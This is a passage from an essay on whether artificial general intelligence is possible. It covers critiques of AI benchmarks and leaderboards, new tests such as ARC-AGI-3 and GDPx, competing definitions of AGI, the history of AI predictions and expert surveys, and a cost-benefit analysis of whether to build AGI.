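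Naam is probably right about the direction, but the size of the gap is less certain because the two sources may time tasks differently. An employee who knows a company's software finishes a job faster than an outsider, so the same job could count as two hours at OpenAI and as a day in a test that timed outsiders. OpenAI's figures are also its own estimates. Even so, success on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months, so the technology doesn't appear to have reached its limit.

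### The case against benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that nobody can model human intelligence, think rising benchmark scores prove little. Their main example in *Why machines will still not rule the world* is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real software problems from public projects. A model solves a problem if its fix passes the project's own tests. Top systems scored nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller, human-checked set.

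In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this set. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that the answers were in their training data.

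Leaked answers raise a model's score, while tests that reject good solutions lower it. The audit found about 82 flawed problems in the full set of 500. A model that failed all 82 but solved the rest without leaked answers would score about 84 per cent. So part of the remaining gap between 80 and 100 per cent came from flawed problems rather than weak models, and a score close to 100 would have been a reason to suspect leaked answers.

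Landgrebe and Smith make similar complaints about multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge. In one experiment, researchers hid one of the wrong options in a question, and some commercial models could guess what it said. That is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects this kind of prior exposure in every setting. Language models used as graders tend to prefer long answers and can be swayed by citations and formatting.

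Rankings by public vote have a different weakness. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. Landgrebe and Smith cite research that found some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, and chance moves each score by about 10 points, the top scorer will look about 19 points better than it is.

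That would be enough to change the current rankings. In late November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the site (now called Arena) with 1,527 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Carbon would win only about 54 per cent of votes against Fable 5.2. Yet PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported earlier that month that Fable 5.2 had overtaken Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used combined score.

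Landgrebe and Smith attribute all of this to Goodhart's law, commonly stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A school that teaches only to the exam may raise its marks without teaching its pupils more. Landgrebe and Smith connect this to distribution shift. A fixed benchmark is a sample from one set of conditions, so they argue that a high score can't show how a system will cope when conditions change.

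They accept that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence but don't provide evidence that it is impossible. A system may still have an ability that a broken test can't establish. They also concede in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully.

### New and hidden tasks

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines can't handle anything missing from their training data, and they expect better tests to confirm this. Testers would have to use material that isn't in that data, and keep replacing it with new material.

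ARC-AGI-3 is close to the test the critics describe, and its result counted against their claim a month before their paper appeared. ARC Prize took the main scores from unpublished games, each with its own rules, so Astra could not have looked up the solutions. It did better than a typical person on most levels. Astra's developers may have trained it on many similar games, but people also come to a new game with years of practice at others, and a learner that can transfer such practice is doing what the critics said it couldn't.

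The defender's better reply is that the games are too limited. ARC Prize says they have fixed rules and clear goals, and don't represent the real world's open-endedness. Success at them doesn't show how a machine would cope with a workplace where goals are vague and people keep changing their minds.

Models score lower on newer tests that more closely resemble real work. SWE-bench Pro uses private code from companies, and leading models solved about 23 per cent of it at its release, compared with over 70 per cent on the older public set. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder, so leaks of the older problems into training data explain only some of the difference.

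In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of 11 fields, from chip design to finance, with a limit of eight hours per task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 10.9 per cent and Astra 9.6 per cent. Every model scored zero in law, and only Carbon scored above zero in finance, where an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files.

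These are poor results for anything called an AGI, though a few things may have made them worse. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters held back Opus 5.5 and Astra in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Astra comes first if those fields and the alignment tasks are left out. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and have a commercial interest in finding things that models can't yet do. It would help to know how often practising lawyers pass the law tasks under the same marking.

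SemiAnalysis plans to update GDPx every three to six months, so it is a good test of Landgrebe and Smith's prediction. The prediction would gain support if scores fell back to where they started with each new edition, however much the models had improved in between. Better scores from later models on tasks written after their training would count against it. A score of zero in law in November 2026 can't settle the matter, since the score of 0.50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 was surpassed in less than six months.

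### Has AGI already arrived?

A commentary in *Nature* in early 2026 argued that large language models already have general intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes the commentary's definition, which requires "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. Typical cases of intelligence set the standard for "sufficient", and the commentary argues that we don't expect perfection when we call a person intelligent.

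Agüera y Arcas reached a similar view earlier by separating how general a system is from how good it is. As he told Musser, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. They were trained only to predict the next word, but doing so required so much knowledge of the world that people could ask them to do almost anything. He is right that chess programs lack this kind of generality, but a system can have it and still be bad at most of the tasks it is given. A builder who wants a machine that matches people also needs it to do those tasks well.

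Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI has been achieved. According to R&D World, he meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. By most other definitions, that second remark means AGI has not been achieved.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's results a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. The efficiency requirement is also hard to meet, because although Astra needed few actions to learn each game, a language model must first read vastly more text than any person does. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, made this objection to Musser. He thinks a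 truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn better than we do.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised neural networks, calls language models "deeply flawed imitators". In a talk in October 2025, he said that people overrate them because of the Eliza effect, the tendency to credit a program with human abilities when it produces human-sounding words. He gave examples of absurd mistakes, such as models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant, and said that systems often fail when they have to go beyond their training.

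The individual mistakes are weak evidence because a later model may not make them. Astra's success with unfamiliar games also counts against the broader claim. But the unevenness Marcus describes still appears in OpenAI's own figures. He doesn't say AGI is impossible. He thinks the mind has many different parts, and he would combine several techniques instead of relying on one large model.

Salvaggio raises a more philosophical objection to the Nature commentary, which assumes functionalism, roughly the view that a machine which consistently behaves intelligently is intelligent. He replies that engineers designed language models to produce the signs we use to recognise thought, so treating those signs as evidence of thought is circular. He would say that passing the bar exam shows only that a model behaves as if it knows the law.

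This is a good reason to distrust a fluent conversation as a test. It is a much weaker objection when the machine's success is checked outside the conversation, and Salvaggio accepts that a machine which behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. Results from legal tests give his point some practical support, since a model can pass an exam for lawyers, yet every model failed all of the legal tasks in GDPx.

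OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of professional tasks. OpenAI's most prominent figures for Astra therefore do not test whether it meets the charter's definition.

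| Standard for AGI | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can attempt almost any request in language (Agüera y Arcas) | Met for several years |
| Broad and fairly deep ability, judged as we judge people (Nature commentary) | Arguably met, depending on what counts as "sufficient" |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Met for one set of small games, if training is not counted |
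| Outperforms people at most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown, and the GDPx results count against it |

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer before Astra's release that he was "70 to 80%" of the way to believing AGI was here. He expected systems within a couple of years to remain uneven, but with a floor high enough to cover almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. If a definition of AGI requires a machine to handle the broad range of human tasks, the floor is a better measure than the average, because the average can rise a long way through gains in mathematics and programming while the score in law stays at zero. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #197* in December that GPT-6.2 Astra, then the latest frontier model, was more intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and that he still did most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5.

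## Past predictions and surveys of experts

Tests of today's systems leave room for disagreement, so people on both sides also appeal to history. Sceptics say that researchers have promised thinking machines since the 1950s and failed to deliver. Their opponents say that critics have been naming things computers would never do for just as long, and that computers have since done many of them.

### Early promises

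In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College and gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. They wanted ten people to spend two months on problems such as using language, forming abstractions and getting machines to improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, find the proposal surprisingly careful. The four men knew as much about computers as almost anyone alive and split the problem into sensible parts, but the problems proved far harder than they expected. Rochester had designed the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits (about 9 kilobytes) of memory. Anyone who hoped to fit a mind into such a machine had to assume most of what a brain does is unnecessary.

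Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, made bolder predictions in 1957. He said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. None of this had come true by 1967. But in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that dated from the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon was right that computers could do these two things, but they took about 40 years rather than ten.

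Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked many early predictions in their original context. Some were as rash as their reputation suggests. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. Other predictions were exaggerated when people repeated them. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained careless errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

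### Dreyfus's case against AI

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked these promises before their deadlines had passed. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he described a pattern of early success, grand claims and then stagnation. A chess program by Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, with poor results. A geometry program had won praise for a supposedly new proof that was more than 1,600 years old.

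Dreyfus thought the trouble lay in the kind of information a computer can use. In betting on a horse race, for example, a program can work from each horse's age, jockey and past results, but sometimes another fact is decisive, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. Nobody can list every fact that might matter. If the program examines all of them, it never finishes, and if it ignores most of them, it will sometimes miss a decisive one. He said a person keeps such facts at the edge of attention without having to examine each one.

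He concluded that digital computers would do well at simple formal problems, make only limited progress in chess and Go, and fail completely at everyday activities such as understanding natural language. His argument, like Kauffman's about engine blocks, wrongly assumes that a program needs a complete list in advance. A language model that reads about the allergy can take it into account, even if nobody gave it a rule about horses and pollen.

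Dreyfus argued that chess programs face a dilemma because they have to judge whether a piece is in danger. If the definition of danger is simple, the program will play crudely. If the definition covers everything relevant, it will have to mention things like the threat of a forced mate, whose definitions refer back to danger, and the program will loop.

In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, which delighted his critics. Dreyfus protested that he had never said a computer couldn't play chess. Strictly speaking he was right, since his remark that no program could play "even amateur chess" described the programs of 1965. But he had also written that there would always be games that people could win and machines couldn't, and that the limits of this kind of chess program would eventually become a matter of principle. His loss didn't refute this,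 because he was only an amateur, but the programs that now beat every human player refute it for practical purposes.

Those programs avoided the dilemma mainly by searching. A program that judges positions crudely, by counting pieces, will take any pawn it can if it looks only one move ahead. With a ten-move search, it may find that taking the pawn loses a rook, so it leaves the pawn alone without needing a definition of danger. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, identified the general mistake in his rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Dreyfus couldn't imagine how a particular algorithm would work, and he took this as a reason to believe that no algorithm could do the job.

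Dreyfus's predictions about symbolic AI, the method that most of the field was using, were much more accurate. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, and he correctly predicted that it would run into trouble with ambiguity and context. Armstrong and colleagues say that he was often right for the right reasons, although he was an outsider and the experts of 1965 had good grounds to doubt him.

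Hubert Dreyfus was wrong to blame the digital computer as well as the rules. He approvingly quoted Shannon's suggestion that tasks such as translation might need a machine whose individual components don't have simple, easily described functions. That fairly describes neural networks, which now translate well on ordinary digital chips. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguished the researchers who manipulated symbols from those who simulated neurons.

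Dreyfus's 1965 paper allowed for "non-digital automata" in the long run, though people often cite him as saying that machines would never think. He pointed out that people eventually made gold from lead, once they gave up alchemy and worked at the level of the atomic nucleus. His argument was about a method, but he applied it too broadly.

### The Lighthill report

In 1973 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, reviewed AI for the council that funded most British university research. He saw some value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but little in the work on general-purpose robots meant to connect the two. One of his main reasons was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger. Because of it, a method that works on a toy problem can fail on a real one. The government then ended support for AI research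 in all but two universities, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes.

Lighthill was right that the methods of the time didn't scale up. But the combinatorial explosion limits programs that search without much guidance, and SAT solvers can solve very large problems that have structure. His report is also hard to score as a prediction, because cutting the funding made progress in Britain less likely whether or not he was right. Funding returned in the 1980s, when companies began to buy narrow "expert systems" and Japan launched its Fifth Generation project.

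### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards to avoid relying on anecdotes. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range.

Gaps of 50 years between predictions were common. About a third put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, which is near enough to make the work seem important but far enough away that the predictor may have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joking claim that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

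By 2012, the dates given in 15 of the predictions had passed, and all 15 predictions were wrong. These failures are weaker evidence against anyone who names a date than 15 independent failures would be, because they all follow from the single fact that nobody had built an AGI by 2012.

The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, such as by a model or by expert authority. Some people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that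 Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The numbers are small, but the groups seem to differ. AGI researchers may expect success sooner because they know more about the subject, or because people who expect it soon are more likely to become AGI researchers. These data can't separate the two explanations.

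Reviewers can disagree about how accurate predictions were even after the dates have passed. In 1999 Kurzweil published many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to mark them, allowing two extra years. The volunteers judged 42 per cent true or weakly true. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had scored himself 102 out of 108 (94 per cent) and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent). Luu, in *futurist predictions*, gave him 7 per cent. Some of the difference may come from which predictions each reviewer chose, but much of it must come from how generously they read them.

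### Which impossibility claims people remember

In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had no faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning. The Wright brothers flew seven years later, and people have quoted Kelvin against sceptics ever since. Far fewer people remember that in 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines and attempts to square the circle with ruler and compass. Inventors have kept proposing such machines, but none has worked, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that squaring the circle this way is impossible.

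People retell refuted claims of impossibility more often than sound ones, because a refutation makes a better story than another failed machine. Suppose critics have made 100 such claims and 90 are true. If people retell only the ten that failed, anyone who learns the history from those stories will think that such claims always fail. The effect grows with time, because a single successful flight can refute the claim that flight will never happen, while no amount of waiting can confirm a claim of that kind.

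How to count impossibility claims is also unclear. Armstrong and colleagues treat the conservation of energy as a prediction that every perpetual motion machine will fail. If that is one claim and Kelvin's is another, half of this sample of two was wrong. If each of 999 failed machines counts as a separate success for the law, only one claim in 1,000 was wrong. The history gives us no basis for choosing between these counts, so it provides no useful base rate for impossibility claims in general.

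A proof or a well-tested law supports a claim of impossibility much better than one expert's doubt does. But such a claim can be right before anyone has proved it. When the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for perpetual motion machines in 1775, physicists had not yet established the general law of conservation of energy, and the Academy relied largely on the long record of failed attempts. Someone who says that AGI is impossible could also be right without a proof.

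Unlike perpetual motion machines, which came no closer to working over the centuries, AI systems have gone from losing to a ten-year-old at chess to beating every human player. That progress could stop short of AGI, but it makes the long record of failure weaker evidence that AGI is impossible.

Some people estimate the chance of achieving artificial general intelligence from the number of years people have tried and failed. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success on the next attempt after n failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). If each of the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop counts as an attempt, the chance for next year is 1/72, or 1.4 per cent, and the chance for the next ten years is about 12 per cent. But the rule assumes that success is possible, so it would have given the same figures for perpetual motion after 70 years of failed attempts.

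### What surveys of experts asked

Surveys ask many people the same question, so they rely less on the predictions of a few famous people. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the article gives few details about the method, and it isn't clear who ran the poll.

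Michie's survey asked scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of a human adult. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent answered 20 years or less, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that these scientists weren't especially optimistic, unlike the famous predictors of the time.

The 50 years ended in 2022, so nearly 60 per cent of the respondents were too optimistic, unless Agüera y Arcas is right that the first large language models were already AGI. The three answers account for everybody, so anyone who thought success would never come must be among the 42 per cent, and the poll can't distinguish them from people who expected it in 60 years.

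*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by Müller and Bostrom, reports a later poll that did let people answer "never". The 170 respondents, polled in 2012 and 2013, came from four groups, one of which consisted of people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. The median date was 2040 for a 50 per cent chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. About 4 per cent of respondents said the chance would never reach 50 per cent, and about 16 per cent said it would never reach 90 per cent.

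AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, and it published its fourth survey in September 2026. In the third, a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents, the forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. It asked others, chosen at random, when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

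An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. A commenter in the forum discussion *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions* calls this gap a strange feature of the survey. People may picture a narrow, well-defined job when they read "task" and a whole working life when they read "occupation". A date that shifts by 69 years depending on the wording is a poor basis for a plan. The date for tasks had also moved 13 years closer since the previous survey, a year earlier.

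Some surveys ask about a method instead of a date. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result supports doubt about the method, but not the claim that AGI is impossible or even far off, because a researcher could reject scaling and still expect a new design to succeed within ten years. It is also unclear how much a language model can be changed, for example by adding long reasoning or software tools, before it no longer counts as a current approach.

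In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to estimate the chance that most members of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This is closer to asking whether AGI will ever exist. The survey set a high standard, under which AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 80 per cent. If AGI does arrive before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 per cent.

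The remaining 20 per cent covers the possibilities that AGI is impossible, that it is possible but not built until after 2100, and that it is built by then but still in dispute. An expert who answers 80 per cent can therefore give at most a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, and would probably give less. This limit applies to at least half the panel.

So only a minority of the people in these surveys think AGI will never be built, though in 2025 a majority thought this method would not produce it. But people who think AGI is impossible are less likely to go into AI research, and the samples include few of the philosophers and psychologists who have argued that it is. Surveys also don't test arguments. If the Ingenia theorem had been sound, an 80 per cent vote against it would not have changed that.

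### How forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but forecasts of test scores can be checked within a year or two. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for experienced forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks in June 2022. On MATH, a set of problems from school competitions, they expected about 13 per cent, and the best system scored 50. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, they expected 57 per cent, and the best system scored about 68. But on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberately misleading pictures, progress was slower than they predicted.

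The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One such miss proves little, because unlikely events sometimes happen, but the Institute said again in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizons was also too low.

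These results don't show that AGI will come sooner than experts think. As Naam argues, benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and forecasts about real jobs have often expected progress too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years, but ten years later hospitals still need radiologists.

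Armstrong and colleagues cite psychological research that found experts judge best when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts. People who forecast benchmark scores have both advantages and still make large errors. People who predict when AGI will arrive get almost no feedback and often disagree about what would count as success. A builder should therefore allow for their dates to be off by much more, whether too early or too late.

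## Whether a builder can act without settling the question

After these arguments, a builder still can't be sure whether AGI is possible. Engineers who set out to build it couldn't be sure either, and several explained why they went ahead.

### Turing's replacement for the question

Turing began his 1950 paper by asking whether machines can think, but later in the paper he called that question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaced it with a question about a party game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part.

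Pennachin and Goertzel explain in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that Turing was responding to people who believed AI was impossible, and that he wanted to show that a program could take a test of intelligence. They think that passing would be enough to show general intelligence, but that a system could have general intelligence without passing. For example, a program without a body would struggle to chat about having the flu, just as people would fail a test of imitating a pocket calculator. Turing also accepted that a machine might lose the imitation game because it thought very differently from a person, but he said nobody need worry about this if a machine could play well anyway.

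The game doesn't show that any machine can win it. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for this, and said the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment. He asked what people should do to make the experiment succeed, and suggested educating a child machine. He also defended working from conjectures, as long as people keep them separate from proven facts, because conjectures suggest useful lines of research.

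### Programs as experiments

The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop took the same approach. It said the study would "proceed on the basis of the conjecture" that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, then went straight on to a list of problems to work on. As the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out, it didn't argue for the conjecture or describe what human intelligence is.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon defended this way of working in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), their Turing Award lecture. They held that each new program is an experiment, because people learn from watching it run, and an unusually convenient one, because programmers can inspect the program to see why it behaved as it did. They proposed that a system that stores and manipulates symbols has everything general intelligence requires, and that nothing without this ability could be generally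 intelligent. They called this a hypothesis and expected experiments to support or count against it.

The experiments went badly for symbolic AI. Researchers who built it learned a lot about its weaknesses, including some that Dreyfus had predicted. But each failure was evidence about one kind of design. A builder who treats her program as an experiment therefore has to decide beforehand what result would make her change the design and what result would make her give up.

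### The reasons AGI engineers gave

Pennachin and Goertzel complained that building AGI had acquired a bad reputation, as if it were like building a perpetual motion machine. They argued that well-established physical laws strongly imply that perpetual motion is impossible, while AGI appears possible by all known science. They therefore called it "merely an engineering problem", though a very difficult one.

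The contrast is fair but limited. Physics doesn't forbid AIXItl either, and nobody will ever run it at a useful size. The absence of a law against something is a reason to keep an open mind about it, but is little help in judging whether a particular project will succeed. Pennachin and Goertzel acknowledged that researchers' intuitions about their own projects had proved "highly chancy", and that the designs in their book contradicted one another so much that many of the contributors had to be significantly wrong. They also allowed that success might come from methods unrelated to any in the book. Researchers mostly outside this small group developed the language models that now lead the field.

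In the outline of a 2007 talk, Wang listed four questions for every AI researcher: what exactly the goal is, whether it is possible, how to reach it most efficiently, and whether people should pursue it at all. He noted that most researchers say the goal is possible and should be pursued, and he spent the rest of the talk on the goal and the method.

Wang and Goertzel answered the sceptics more directly in the introduction to a book from the 2006 workshop. Wang's list of the eight objections they addressed includes "AGI is impossible" and "It is too early to work on AGI". He thinks some doubts about whether AGI is possible come from misunderstanding the aim, which was a machine that could learn to solve a problem in any domain if it had suitable experience. That answers critics who attack the naive reading of "general", but not those who doubt that a machine can match people.

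In the preface to Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Goertzel argued that it was not too early to work on AGI because researchers now had enough tools to think about it in detail and make serious attempts. His evidence was that the contributors had moved from theories that assumed almost unlimited computing power to specific designs and early experiments. This shows that researchers had enough to start work, which requires much less than finishing it.

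Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017), in *Toward the Starting Line*, were less confident and proposed an engineering programme anyway. They called the feasibility question "wide open", said nobody had defined the goal clearly, and warned that the computing power needed might be prohibitive. They suggested starting with control theory, the branch of engineering behind cruise control. Cruise control measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver wants, and adjusts the engine to reduce the difference. An AGI would also sense its surroundings, act on them and correct itself, but it would have to learn what to measure and how to respond.

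Alpcan and colleagues doubted that gradual improvements to the AI of their time could lead to AGI without a big conceptual leap. They said that problems such as computer vision and understanding language might need AGI. Gradual improvements have since made machines much better at both, so either these problems need less than AGI or researchers were closer to being ready to start building AGI than Alpcan and colleagues thought.

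### Pursuit and acceptance

These engineers rely on a distinction that the philosopher Larry Laudan described in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means working on it because it seems worth trying. Scientists often pursue ideas they don't accept, and may even work on two that contradict each other. In the early nineteenth century, for example, chemists took an interest in John Dalton's atomic theory because it seemed promising, even though it had explained relatively little so far.

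Laudan proposed different standards for accepting a theory and for pursuing it. Acceptance should depend on how many important problems the theory has solved compared with its rivals, and pursuit on how fast it has been solving them lately. Researchers can therefore have good reason to work on a young theory long before they have good reason to accept it.

So a builder can start work on AGI while saying she doesn't know whether it is possible, without contradicting herself. Recent AI also does well by Laudan's standard for whether research is worth pursuing, since test scores have risen very fast. But Dreyfus compared this kind of reasoning to the first man to climb a tree claiming progress towards reaching the Moon. Fast progress on easy problems may not continue on hard ones.

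Pursuit can also mean anything from a weekend's programming to building a hundred-billion-dollar data centre. Under Laudan's distinction, it is reasonable to try something without believing in it, but the distinction doesn't determine how much to spend.

### When building pays

To decide that, a builder has to compare the cost with what she might gain. Let p be the chance that the project succeeds, V the value of success to her and C the cost, including whatever she gives up by not using the money elsewhere. If failure brings her nothing, building pays on average when

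p × V > C, or equivalently p > C/V.

Suppose C is 1 and V is 50. The threshold is then 1/50, or 2 per cent. If the builder puts the chance of success at 5 per cent, her expected net gain is 0.05 × 50 − 1 = 1.5.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a builder and a sceptic can agree about the odds and still disagree about what to do. If the chance of success is 5 per cent, the builder expects to fail 19 times out of 20. The sceptic is right that the project will almost certainly fail, but that alone doesn't give the builder a reason to stop.

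### What a debate is worth

She could also postpone the decision and pay for a thorough debate about whether AGI is possible. The value of information is how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they answer a question first. The debate is valuable in this sense only if it might change what she does.

Suppose she thinks the debate could move her estimate to anything between 3 and 7 per cent. Her expected gain from building would be 0.5 at 3 per cent and 2.5 at 7 per cent. She would build in either case, so the debate has no value for this decision.

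Now suppose that her estimate is 5 per cent and the debate has a 25 per cent chance of proving the project hopeless. If it does, she saves the cost of 1. If it doesn't, her estimate rises to 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7 per cent, because some of the ways to fail have dropped out. Her expected gain is then

0.75 × (0.0667 × 50 − 1) = 1.75,

compared with 1.5 if she builds without a debate. The difference is 0.25, which is also the 25 per cent chance of a proof times the cost of 1 that it would save. She should hold the debate if it costs less than that.

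A debate also delays the work. If the delay reduces the value of success by a tenth, from 50 to 45, the expected gain with the debate falls to 0.05 × 45 − 0.75 = 1.5. Starting straight away has the same expected gain, so the debate would bring her no benefit even if it were free.

The debate can also end in the wrong verdict. Suppose it still ends in "hopeless" 25 per cent of the time, but wrongly rejects one in ten of the projects that would have succeeded. She then loses an average of 0.05 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.25 in missed successes, which cancels what she saves. A verdict of "hopeless" then leaves a 2 per cent chance of success, exactly her threshold, so it gives her no reason to stop.

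Something like this happened with neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what simple networks can't do. The easiest example involves a single artificial neuron with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if ax + by is greater than some threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that it should output 1 when exactly one input is 1:

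- For the inputs 0 and 0 it must output 0, so t can't be negative.
- For 1 and 0 it must output 1, so a is greater than t.
- For 0 and 1 it must also output 1, so b is greater than t.
- But then a + b is greater than 2t, and so greater than t, and the neuron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

No choice of a, b and t avoids this. A network with one more layer succeeds easily, because one neuron can detect "at least one", another "both", and a third can combine their outputs. Minsky and Papert thought that extending their simple networks to more layers would probably be sterile, but they called this an intuitive judgement and invited others to test it. Alpcan and colleagues recall that the book helped give the rival symbolic approach an advantage for a while, and that later discoveries overcame the limits. The theorems were correct, but anyone who abandoned neural networks because of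 them was relying on the guess about extra layers.

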